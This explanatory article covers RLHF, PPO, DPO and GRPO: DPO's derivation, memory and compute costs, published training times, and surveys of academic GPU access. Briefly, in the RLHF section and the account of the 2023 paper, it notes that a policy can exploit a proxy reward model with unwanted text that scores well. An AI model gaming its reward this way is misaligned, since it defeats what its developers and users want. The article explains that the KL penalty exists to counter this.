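# Academic compute budgets and the spread of Direct Preference Optimization in preference-learning research

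## How preference learning worked before DPO and what DPO removed

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on examples of better and worse answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It has the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, but it needs fewer neural networks and a much simpler training program. University groups could run it on hardware they already had, and many papers on DPO and its variants followed.

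Pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, teaches it to continue a text with plausible next tokens (words or pieces of words), but not to act as an assistant. If someone asks a pretrained model how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, it may well continue with three more laundry questions, because many web pages list questions that way. The usual first fix is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers and the model trains to imitate them.

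After SFT, the model answers the wine question, but the quality of its answers varies. One sampled answer might be to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and work in dish soap before washing. Another might be that red wine comes from grapes and is hard to remove. Someone who would struggle to write the ideal answer can still easily tell which of these is better. Recording that judgment produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected).

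In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected comparisons rather than absolute scores because they had tried scores early on and found that people could not give consistent fine-grained ones. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

### The three stages of RLHF

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI assembled the method that later language-model work adopted. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied a three-stage version to general requests from OpenAI's customers, producing InstructGPT.

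It starts with SFT, on about 13,000 prompts. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the model answers.

Next comes the reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields a preference pair for every two answers in it (36 pairs from nine answers). The reward model is a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To get from pairs to scores it relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Then the probability that a person picks $y_c$ is

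$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the blotting advice scores 2.0 and the remark about grapes 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers the blotting advice is $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 82%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. A probability is the right output because people disagree; the InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because only their difference matters, and DPO depends on this property.

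The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model, called the "policy", writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts need no human labels; InstructGPT used 31,000 of them. The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO collects samples from the current policy, then takes several gradient steps on them, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change any probability ratio by more than a set amount, such as 20%. The samples then no longer reflect the updated policy, so it has to produce new ones. A language model trained with PPO therefore has to generate a lot of text throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues' runs used two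 million generated samples, compared with 60,000 human labels for their summarization models.

PPO as these groups used it also needs a value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect, so that updates can depend on whether an answer earned more than expected. Stiennon and colleagues kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because sharing them risked damaging the policy early in training. Their policy, reward model and value function were all the same size. With a frozen copy of the SFT model, one training run involved four full-sized networks.

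The frozen copy is there because a reward model is only a proxy. Push hard enough against it and the policy will find odd text that scores well and that nobody wants. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

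The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the term stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

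With this pipeline, OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, whose answers labelers preferred to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The pipeline was hard to reproduce outside the big companies. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to get open-source versions working, and that most "aligned" open models had only been through SFT.

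### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO uses the objective above unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues observed that this objective has a closed-form solution, which makes the reward model unnecessary. The argument takes four steps.

Step 1 is to find the best policy for a given reward. Writing the KL term out as an average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, for each prompt, of

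$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition the quantity to minimize equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model with the probability of every answer multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This result was already known from earlier work on reinforcement learning. The formula is hard to use directly because the rescaling factor $Z(x)$, called the partition function,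 is a sum over every answer the model could write, and estimating it takes a lot of computation.

Step 2 turns the formula around. For any policy $\pi$, let $h_\pi(x,y)$ stand for $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable that policy makes an answer than the reference model does. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

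If you know the optimal policy, you can read the reward off it. $Z(x)$ is still there.

Step 3 puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which only uses the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi^*}(x,y_c) - h_{\pi^*}(x,y_r)\big]\Big).$$

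Step 4 replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fits it to the recorded choices exactly as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Computing it requires four log-probabilities per pair, all for text that already exists. The core of the code is about four lines long.

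Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. The proof establishes where the optimum lies, but not how close a model gets to it when trained on a finite set of preference pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that there is no theoretical guarantee that lowering the DPO loss raises expected reward.

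What a training step does is easiest to see in the gradient. Writing $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right].$$

The last term raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The $\sigma$ factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit rewards put the two answers in the wrong order and shrinks toward zero once they put them in the right order by a wide margin. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little further effect. The weight matters in practice. In the 2023 experiments, a baseline called Unlikelihood, which raises one probability and lowers the other without such a weight,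 produced summaries that mostly repeated the word "when".

### One pair in numbers

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so realistic values are large negative numbers. In the wine example, suppose the reference model gives the blotting advice −42 and the remark about grapes −36. The remark is more probable because it is shorter and blander. The table shows this pair in four possible states of the model during training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the 2023 paper.

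| State of the model | Chosen | Rejected | β × margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, identical to the reference | −42 | −36 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Moved the right way | −40 | −41 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.332 |
| Moved the wrong way | −45 | −35 | −0.4 | 0.913 | 0.599 |
| Both answers less probable | −44 | −45 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.332 |

In the second row, the chosen answer has gained 2 relative to the reference and the rejected one has lost 5. The margin is $2 - (-5) = 7$, which $\beta$ scales to 0.7. Then $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, the loss is $-\log 0.668 = 0.403$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.7) = 0.332$.

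A margin of 7 means the odds of the good answer over the bad one have risen by a factor of $e^7$, about 1,100. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the implied chance that a person prefers the good answer is only 67%. So a small $\beta$ lets the model move a long way from the reference before the loss flattens out.

The last row is more troubling because the good answer has become less probable than it was at the start. The loss is still the same as in the second row, since it depends only on the margin. Lambert describes this happening in real runs, and several later variants try to prevent it.

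### What the May 2023 paper tested

Rafailov and colleagues ran three experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the sentiment task, a GPT-2 model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A pretrained classifier replaced human judges and labeled six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The true reward is therefore known, so one can plot how much of it each method earns at each distance from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned the most reward at every distance. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward. A faulty reward model cannot explain that result, which suggests that the difference lay in how well each method optimized.

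The summarization experiment used 64,832 human preference comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. DPO and PPO started from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones that people had written. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). PPO's quality dropped sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's held up. When the two were compared directly, human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt asked for concision and 47% when it didn't. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

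That is a modest lead over one PPO baseline, and weak evidence suggests that the baseline was not PPO at its best. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model beat human-written summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the base models and judges were different.

The comparison with PPO is weaker still for single-turn dialogue, because the experiment had no working PPO model. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. They tried a publicly available PPO model for the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than an untuned base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this procedure, which takes far more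 computation, and was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's preferred answers.

From these results, the authors concluded that DPO was "at least as effective as existing methods", including PPO-based RLHF, with almost no tuning. The evidence supports that for small models on narrow tasks. The authors left open whether the result would hold for models orders of magnitude larger, and whether a DPO model could label its own new answers to make use of prompts without human judgments. A slight late decline in the dialogue runs also made them wonder whether DPO over-optimizes its implicit reward, as RLHF can with an explicit one. Finally, they asked whether DPO generalizes as well as a policy that learned from an explicit reward function, a question on which researchers were still publishing papers three years later. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between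 Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reports controlled experiments in which an explicit preference model, the component that DPO had dropped, is a key reason why iterative versions of DPO beat the original.

### Offline and online training

Most of the later argument about DPO depends on the distinction between offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, and online training, which generates and scores new answers as it goes. Lanchantin and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, measured by the number of training steps, $s$, between updates to the model that writes the answers. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, where the newest version of the model writes every answer, offline at $s = \infty$, where the model writing the answers never changes, and semi-online in between. PPO has to stay near the online end because its updates are only reliable close to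 the policy that wrote the samples. DPO in its original form is offline.

The DPO loss doesn't depend on who wrote the two answers, so researchers can sample new ones from the model being trained (on-policy data), rank them with a reward model, and apply the same formula, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. But this online version of DPO brings back text generation and the reward model, so it loses much of the compute savings that made DPO attractive.

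In offline training, the model gets no feedback on the answers it generates as it trains. Suppose the laundry model drifts into recommending bleach for everything. If no answer in the dataset mentions bleach, no training example directly corrects the habit. An online method would sample some of the bleach answers and score them, and a good reward model would give them low scores.

Older papers use "online" and "offline" differently. Ziegler and colleagues called training "online" if people kept labeling new samples while the policy trained, and "offline" if they collected all the labels before training. Stiennon and colleagues moved to the "offline setting" in that sense, collecting labels in large batches, but they still trained with PPO, so their training was online by the definition above.

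### What disappeared and what stayed

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop, including the loop's constant text generation and PPO's value network. It keeps SFT and the reference model, although the reference model's log-probabilities can be computed once in advance, which saves memory.

DPO also still needs preference data. The 2023 paper used preference data for summarization and dialogue that OpenAI and Anthropic had already collected and released. A university group that adopted DPO could do without a reward model, but it likewise depended on answers that others had generated and judged. Later datasets such as UltraFeedback use a strong language model to judge the answers, which makes labels much easier to get, though not free.

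Even with data available, DPO did not catch on immediately. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, attributes the delay to the time it took people to discover that DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates. The first popular DPO models arrived that autumn. Lambert says the method "catalyzed an entire academic movement" and gives three reasons for its impact: it uses less compute, it is easier to implement from scratch, and it is easier to get working. Only the first concerns computing budgets. A group with ample compute might still have chosen DPO to avoid months of debugging PPO, which makes it hard to isolate how budgets influenced DPO's spread and what researchers chose to study.

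## What PPO, DPO and GRPO cost to run

PPO is more expensive than DPO because it keeps more networks in memory and generates new text throughout training. Memory determines the smallest machine that can run a method, and text generation strongly affects how long the run takes. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, falls in between. It needs only slightly more memory than DPO, but it generates text during training as PPO does.

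### One training step

In a PPO step, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model, reference model and value network process them. PPO then updates the policy and the value network, while the reward and reference models stay frozen. A DPO step needs only the policy, which it trains, and the frozen reference model.

GRPO drops the value network. To tell whether an answer did better than expected, it samples $K$ answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average of its group:

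$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

Suppose four answers to the question about the wine stain score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages $A_i$ are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, even though generating the answers still took time.

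Basic GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, whereas PPO's value network can distinguish between tokens. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich analysis of training systems, gives this as one reason some groups still use PPO.

### Memory for a 7B model

Training with Adam, the standard optimizer, in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. A frozen network needs only the 2-byte weight. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, use the same rule. For a model with 7 billion parameters, with all networks the same size, it gives:

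- PPO: two trained networks at 112 GB each and two frozen ones at 14 GB each, or 252 GB.
- GRPO with a reward model: one trained and two frozen, or 140 GB. If a program checks the answers instead, as it can in mathematics, this falls to 126 GB.
- DPO: one trained and one frozen, or 126 GB.
- DPO with the reference model's log-probabilities computed beforehand: one trained network, or 112 GB, the same as SFT.

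These figures leave out the working memory for generation and the memory for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Activation memory grows with batch size and answer length.

Memory use scales with model size, at about 36 GB per billion parameters for PPO and 18 GB for DPO. Most of the experiments below use NVIDIA A100 or H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB each, so a 7B model needs at least four of them for PPO and two for DPO. A standard server holds eight, or 640 GB in total. Memory alone therefore does not rule out PPO at this size for a group with a whole server, but it does for a group with two GPUs.

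Lambert says that caching the reference log-probabilities in this way cuts peak memory by about 50%. In the arithmetic above, it saves 14 GB out of 126, or 11%. Caching can save half only when the policy takes up no more memory than the reference model. The two common cases are LoRA and a run that splits the policy's 112 GB evenly across eight GPUs, 14 GB to each, but puts a complete 14 GB copy of the reference model on every GPU. In the second case, caching halves the 28 GB on each GPU.

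### What LoRA changes

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, it replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is 4,096 × $r$ and $A$ is $r$ × 4,096. At rank $r = 32$, LoRA trains 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Applying rank-32 LoRA to every linear layer of a typical 7B model adds about 80 million trained parameters. These take 1.3 GB at 16 bytes each, and the frozen model takes another 14 GB.

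A DPO run with LoRA therefore needs 15 GB for the policy, plus another 14 GB if it loads the reference model separately. In that case, caching the reference scores saves 14 of the 29 GB, which is close to Lambert's figure. A simpler way to save the same memory is to switch off the matrices that LoRA adds. They are the only difference between the two models, so switching them off turns the policy back into the reference model. A program that does this already holds only one copy of the model, so caching saves it some computation but no memory.

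Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft applied the same technique to PPO in *Efficient RLHF* (2023). The value network normally starts as a copy of the reward model, so switching off its LoRA matrices recovers the reward model too. They then trained one base model with two output layers, one for text and one for rewards, so that all four roles share one set of frozen weights, a method they call Hydra-PPO.

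| 7B model, before activations | Full training | LoRA, separate copies | LoRA, one shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 GB | 59 GB | 17 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 140 GB | 43 GB | 15 GB |
| DPO | 126 GB | 29 GB | 15 GB |
| DPO, cached reference scores | 112 GB | 15 GB | 15 GB |

The measurements fit this well. For Llama 7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, Santacroce and colleagues report that the networks take 53.2 GB in PPO with LoRA and 15.9 GB in Hydra-PPO. With activations, ordinary LoRA-PPO took 68 GB, which fits on one A100. Their figure for full PPO, 220 GB per GPU, is a scaled-up estimate. Only 112 GB of it is for the networks, so it must be based on a different layout from the one assumed here.

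LoRA therefore removes most of DPO's memory advantage, and already did in 2023, when DPO appeared. It is less clear whether LoRA-PPO trains as good a model as full PPO. The Microsoft team never ran full PPO because of its "extreme cost". GPT-4 judged LoRA-PPO slightly better than SFT on average for Llama 7B (expected win rates of 50.7% and 48.6% against all the methods tested). Hydra-PPO reached 55.5% on Llama 7B but did worse than LoRA-PPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

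LoRA does much less for running time. Every pass still goes through the full model, and PPO still has to write its answers.

### Why generation takes so long

Besta and colleagues compare the three methods by work (the total number of operations) and depth (the longest chain of operations that must run one after another). Depth sets a lower limit on running time however many GPUs are available. The table follows their analysis. Its last row adds a rule of thumb from Li and colleagues that a model with $P$ parameters takes about $2P$ operations per token for a forward pass and about $6P$ for a forward and backward pass together.

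| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes answers during training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forward passes for scoring | Reference, reward, value | Reference, reward | Reference |
| Networks updated | Policy, value | Policy | Policy |
| Passes in series to generate a $T$-token answer | $T$ | $T$ | None |
| Operations per token, roughly | $20P$ | $12P$ | $8P$ |

PPO takes only two and a half times as many operations per token as DPO, and generation accounts for just $2P$ of its $20P$ operations. But generation is slow because each new token depends on the ones before it, so writing a 500-token answer takes about 500 sequential passes through the model. Reading an existing 500-token answer takes one pass, because the GPU can process all the positions at once. GRPO removes the value network's memory and computation but still generates answers one token at a time.

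Those 500 passes also use the GPU inefficiently. For each one, the GPU has to fetch all 14 GB of a 7B model's weights from memory, which takes an A100 about 7 milliseconds, and then does very little arithmetic with them. The fetches add up to 3.5 seconds for one answer. Generating many answers together helps a lot, since a single fetch serves them all. But each answer needs its own cache of earlier results, which takes about half a gigabyte per thousand tokens for an older 7B model and less for newer designs. Long answers cause further delay because the rest of the batch has to wait for them. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured GPU utilization below 40% during generation.

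The share of each training step spent on generation varies with the setup. In the Microsoft experiment with LoRA-PPO, which processed one sample at a time, generation and scoring took 17.23 of 18.75 seconds, or 92%. In *NeMo-Aligner*, NVIDIA's Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 70B on twelve servers of eight H100s, with a dedicated text-generation engine. Generation took 35.8 of 53.7 seconds per step, or 67%. Li and colleagues generated 1,024 answers at a time with a 4-billion-parameter model on eight A100s, and generation took 181 of 582 seconds, or 31%.

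Generation usually takes longer than any other step, but not always more than half the total time. Besta and colleagues note that a well-built system can score finished answers while it is still generating longer ones. Yan and colleagues built such a system and ran PPO 1.8 to 2.8 times faster.

The step times from Li and colleagues also allow a rough comparison of the three methods. Their full PPO step took 582 seconds, including 38 for the value network to evaluate answers and 151 to update it. GRPO has no value network, so its step would take about 393 seconds. A DPO step on the same amount of text would need only the policy update, at 160 seconds, and one forward pass through a frozen model, at about 43, for a total of about 203 seconds. With decent software, DPO therefore takes perhaps a third as long as PPO per token.

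Much of the remaining difference comes from how much text each run processes. The 300-step PPO run generated 307,200 answers to mathematics problems and processed about 1.2 billion tokens. One pass through the roughly 64,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback covers about 128,000 chat answers. If these average 500 tokens with their prompts, the pass processes about 64 million tokens.

### Measured training times

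Published times are a poor guide to how much longer one method takes than another, because few papers ran PPO and DPO on the same model, data and hardware. Most of the available figures also come from papers promoting a method that needs less compute. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, timed PPO to show the advantage of their own method, WSPO, which trains a large model to copy the changes that preference training made to a small one. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, propose leaving the language model unchanged and steering it with a reward model as it writes, so they had reason to present both PPO and DPO as compute-intensive. Yan and colleagues proposed a faster PPO, and Li and colleagues proposed a PPO without a separate reward signal or value-network training. This doesn't make the measurements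 wrong, but none of these researchers had much reason to optimize the baseline.

The table converts the times to GPU-hours, one GPU running for one hour.

| Source | Method and model | Hardware | Length of run | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | PPO, 7B | 8 H100 | 5,724 steps, batch 32 | 95–120 hours | 760–960 |
| Yan and colleagues | PPO, 7B | 8 H200 | About 600 steps, batch 112 | 4,300 minutes | 573 |
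| Yan and colleagues | PPO, 3B | 8 A100 | About 1,000 steps, batch 112 | 13,000 minutes | 1,733 |
| Li and colleagues | PPO with a verifier, 4B | 8 A100 | 300 steps, batch 1,024 | 48.5 hours | 388 |
| Rashid and colleagues | PPO, 1B | 1 A100 | 10,000 answers | 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| Rashid and colleagues | DPO with LoRA, 1B | 1 A40 | One pass through the data | 150 minutes | 2.5 |
| Rashid and colleagues | PPO, 2.8B | 4 A100 | 10,000 answers | 29 minutes | 1.9 |
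| Rashid and colleagues | DPO with LoRA, 2.8B | 1 A40 | One pass through the data | 152 minutes | 2.5 |
| Rashid and colleagues | DPO with LoRA, 7B | 1 A100 | One pass through the data | 223 minutes | 3.7 |

The PPO figures differ by a factor of almost a thousand, mostly because some runs were much longer than others. Rashid and colleagues are the only ones here who timed both methods. Their PPO runs used less GPU time than their DPO runs, but PPO stopped after 10,000 generated answers, while DPO went through a whole preference dataset and ran on a slower card, the A40. Their results show that a short PPO run on a small model can finish in an afternoon on one GPU, but not which method needs less GPU time to reach a given result.

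Software efficiency also affects running time. The 95 to 120 hours that Zhu and colleagues report amount to 60 to 75 seconds per step. If each step covered 32 answers, that is 15 to 19 GPU-seconds per answer. Li and colleagues needed about 4.5 GPU-seconds per answer on older GPUs, although their answers ran to thousands of tokens. Their model was smaller and their setup lighter, with no KL penalty and a program instead of a reward model, but inefficient code in the slower run probably still explains a good part of the gap.

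Zhu and colleagues report that WSPO took 54 minutes on the same eight H100s, against four to five days for PPO. They give no time for DPO, but WSPO is also offline and allows a rough estimate. By operation count, DPO does about 1.8 times as much work per training example, mainly because it reads two answers instead of one. That suggests about 100 minutes, or 13 GPU-hours. Zephyr, a well-known 7B model from 2023, took two to four hours of DPO on 16 A100s, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. PPO runs at this size took several hundred GPU-hours, so research groups seem to have typically seen a difference of ten times or more, even though the methods differ by much less per token when both run on good software.

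### Costs that DPO training times leave out

DPO's training times don't include the time taken to create the dataset. Besta and colleagues' comparison leaves DPO's generation entry blank because generation happens before the training loop. A group that downloads UltraFeedback can skip this step, but a group that wants answers from its own model has to generate them. At the speed Li and colleagues achieved, writing two long answers to each of 64,000 prompts would take about 50 GPU-hours, possibly more than the DPO run itself. Chat answers are shorter and would take a fraction of that time. The group also has to pay for a judge, usually a strong language model.

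DPO and PPO both need preference data, and PPO also has to generate text during training. GRPO can avoid preference data by using a program to check answers, but only for tasks that have checkable answers.

Tuning multiplies the compute that training requires. For their dialogue experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried five values of the KL weight $\beta$. They then tried six on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model that its developers had already trained on preferences. The six DPO runs scored between 35.7 and 39.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, so none improved on the model's starting score of 39.7. SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, did much worse in their tests. With two recommended settings, it lowered an 8B Llama model's score on the same benchmark from 50.3 to 0.0 and 3.5. Zhu and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own, and a more thorough search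 might have found better settings, but it would have required more runs.

DPO's training curves are not enough to decide which run to keep. In the dialogue experiment, the implicit reward climbed close to 1, but Zhu and colleagues found that this did not necessarily mean better answers. They needed outside judges, and chose GPT-4o-mini partly to save money. The three chat benchmarks they used contain 1,385 prompts in total, so testing six settings on all three would take at least 8,310 judgments. They also checked the results with Qwen2.5-72B, whose weights alone take up 144 GB in 16-bit form, more than DPO needs to train a 7B model. Chat models trained with PPO need the same tests, but evaluation is a larger share of the total cost when training is cheaper.

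### The engineering cost of PPO

GPU-hours also exclude the time people spend getting PPO to work. At NVIDIA, Shen and colleagues ran the policy and the value network as separate jobs on separate servers, which exchanged answers and scores over the network. To save GPU memory, they kept the frozen models' weights in ordinary memory and swapped them in when needed. Separate programs generated text and trained the model, so the new weights had to be copied across at the end of every training step, which took about 3 seconds. The team also added a way to send extra prompts to GPUs that finished early. Their configuration for the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used 126 servers.

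A 7B model on one server needs much less of this, but even there PPO can fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. Santacroce and colleagues found that their LoRA-PPO models learned to repeat themselves on questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, and several attempts to fix this failed. When training broke down for Li and colleagues, the policy either became so certain that it stopped varying its answers or gave more and more random ones. They traced both failures to taking several gradient steps on each batch of samples, which is what PPO was designed to do. Taking only one step per batch made training stable, but it meant not reusing text that took a lot of compute to generate.

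A group starting this kind of training today can download code that it would have had to write in 2023, when DPO appeared. Besta and colleagues review thirteen frameworks for such training, many of them newer than DPO. But Li and colleagues used one of the modern libraries, and their study of stability still took 74 runs.

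## How much computing power university researchers had

In the spring of 2024, a typical university researcher could use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. If those were A100s, a student could do twenty full DPO runs on a 7B model in one to two weeks. Twenty PPO runs on a model of that size, each as long as the runs some groups published, would have taken about a year. Researchers could still do short PPO runs on smaller models, so the shortage mainly limited the scale of PPO research.

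### Two surveys

The figure of four GPUs comes from a survey reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University. For three weeks in April 2024, they circulated a questionnaire by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by several universities. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The questions concerned what one person or project could use, so a large campus cluster counted only for the part a respondent could get.

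Better-equipped respondents had four GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 (a desktop card with 24 GB of memory), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB). One respondent in ten could use H100s. Some reported waiting two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

Few respondents could rent more computing power, since 85% had no cloud budget. Universities prefer to buy hardware because it costs less over time. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. 41% of respondents said their cluster could not run one job across several servers, so any model they trained had to fit on a single machine. By the memory arithmetic for full training, eight 80 GB GPUs can hold the networks needed to train models of up to about 17 billion parameters with PPO and about 35 billion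 with DPO, not counting the memory for activations.

Of the respondents, 66% rated their access to GPUs at 3 out of 5 or lower. A rating of 3 did not indicate poor access, since it meant a respondent could run many, but not all, of the experiments they wanted.

An older and larger survey points to a similar number of GPUs. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed natural language processing researchers in July 2021, almost two years before DPO. They emailed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, and advertised on Twitter. About a quarter of the 312 respondents worked in industry. Among the 229 who gave a number of GPUs, 62% had fewer than eight, and 87.8% had access to only 9.7% of all the GPUs reported. That is about 200 people with some 1,090 GPUs, an average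 of between five and six each.

The 9.7% depends heavily on a few answers. Fifteen people reported more than 100 GPUs each, and together they account for 85.6% of the total of roughly 11,200. The largest answer, 3,000, is more than a quarter of the total. Because the total adds up individual answers, it may also count a cluster twice if two respondents shared it. The share of people with fewer than eight GPUs doesn't have this problem and is safer to rely on.

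In the same survey, 57.4% said that a lack of computing power had kept them from running experiments important to one of their projects in the previous year, and 30.1% had received reviews asking for experiments they lacked the resources to run. A reviewer who asks for a PPO baseline in a paper about DPO may well be making such a request.

Lee and colleagues found less of a gap between universities and companies than they expected. People at large companies reported having more GPUs than academics did, but the pairwise differences were not statistically significant, and people at small companies reported some of the lowest numbers. A method that ran on a few GPUs would therefore have appealed to many people outside universities.

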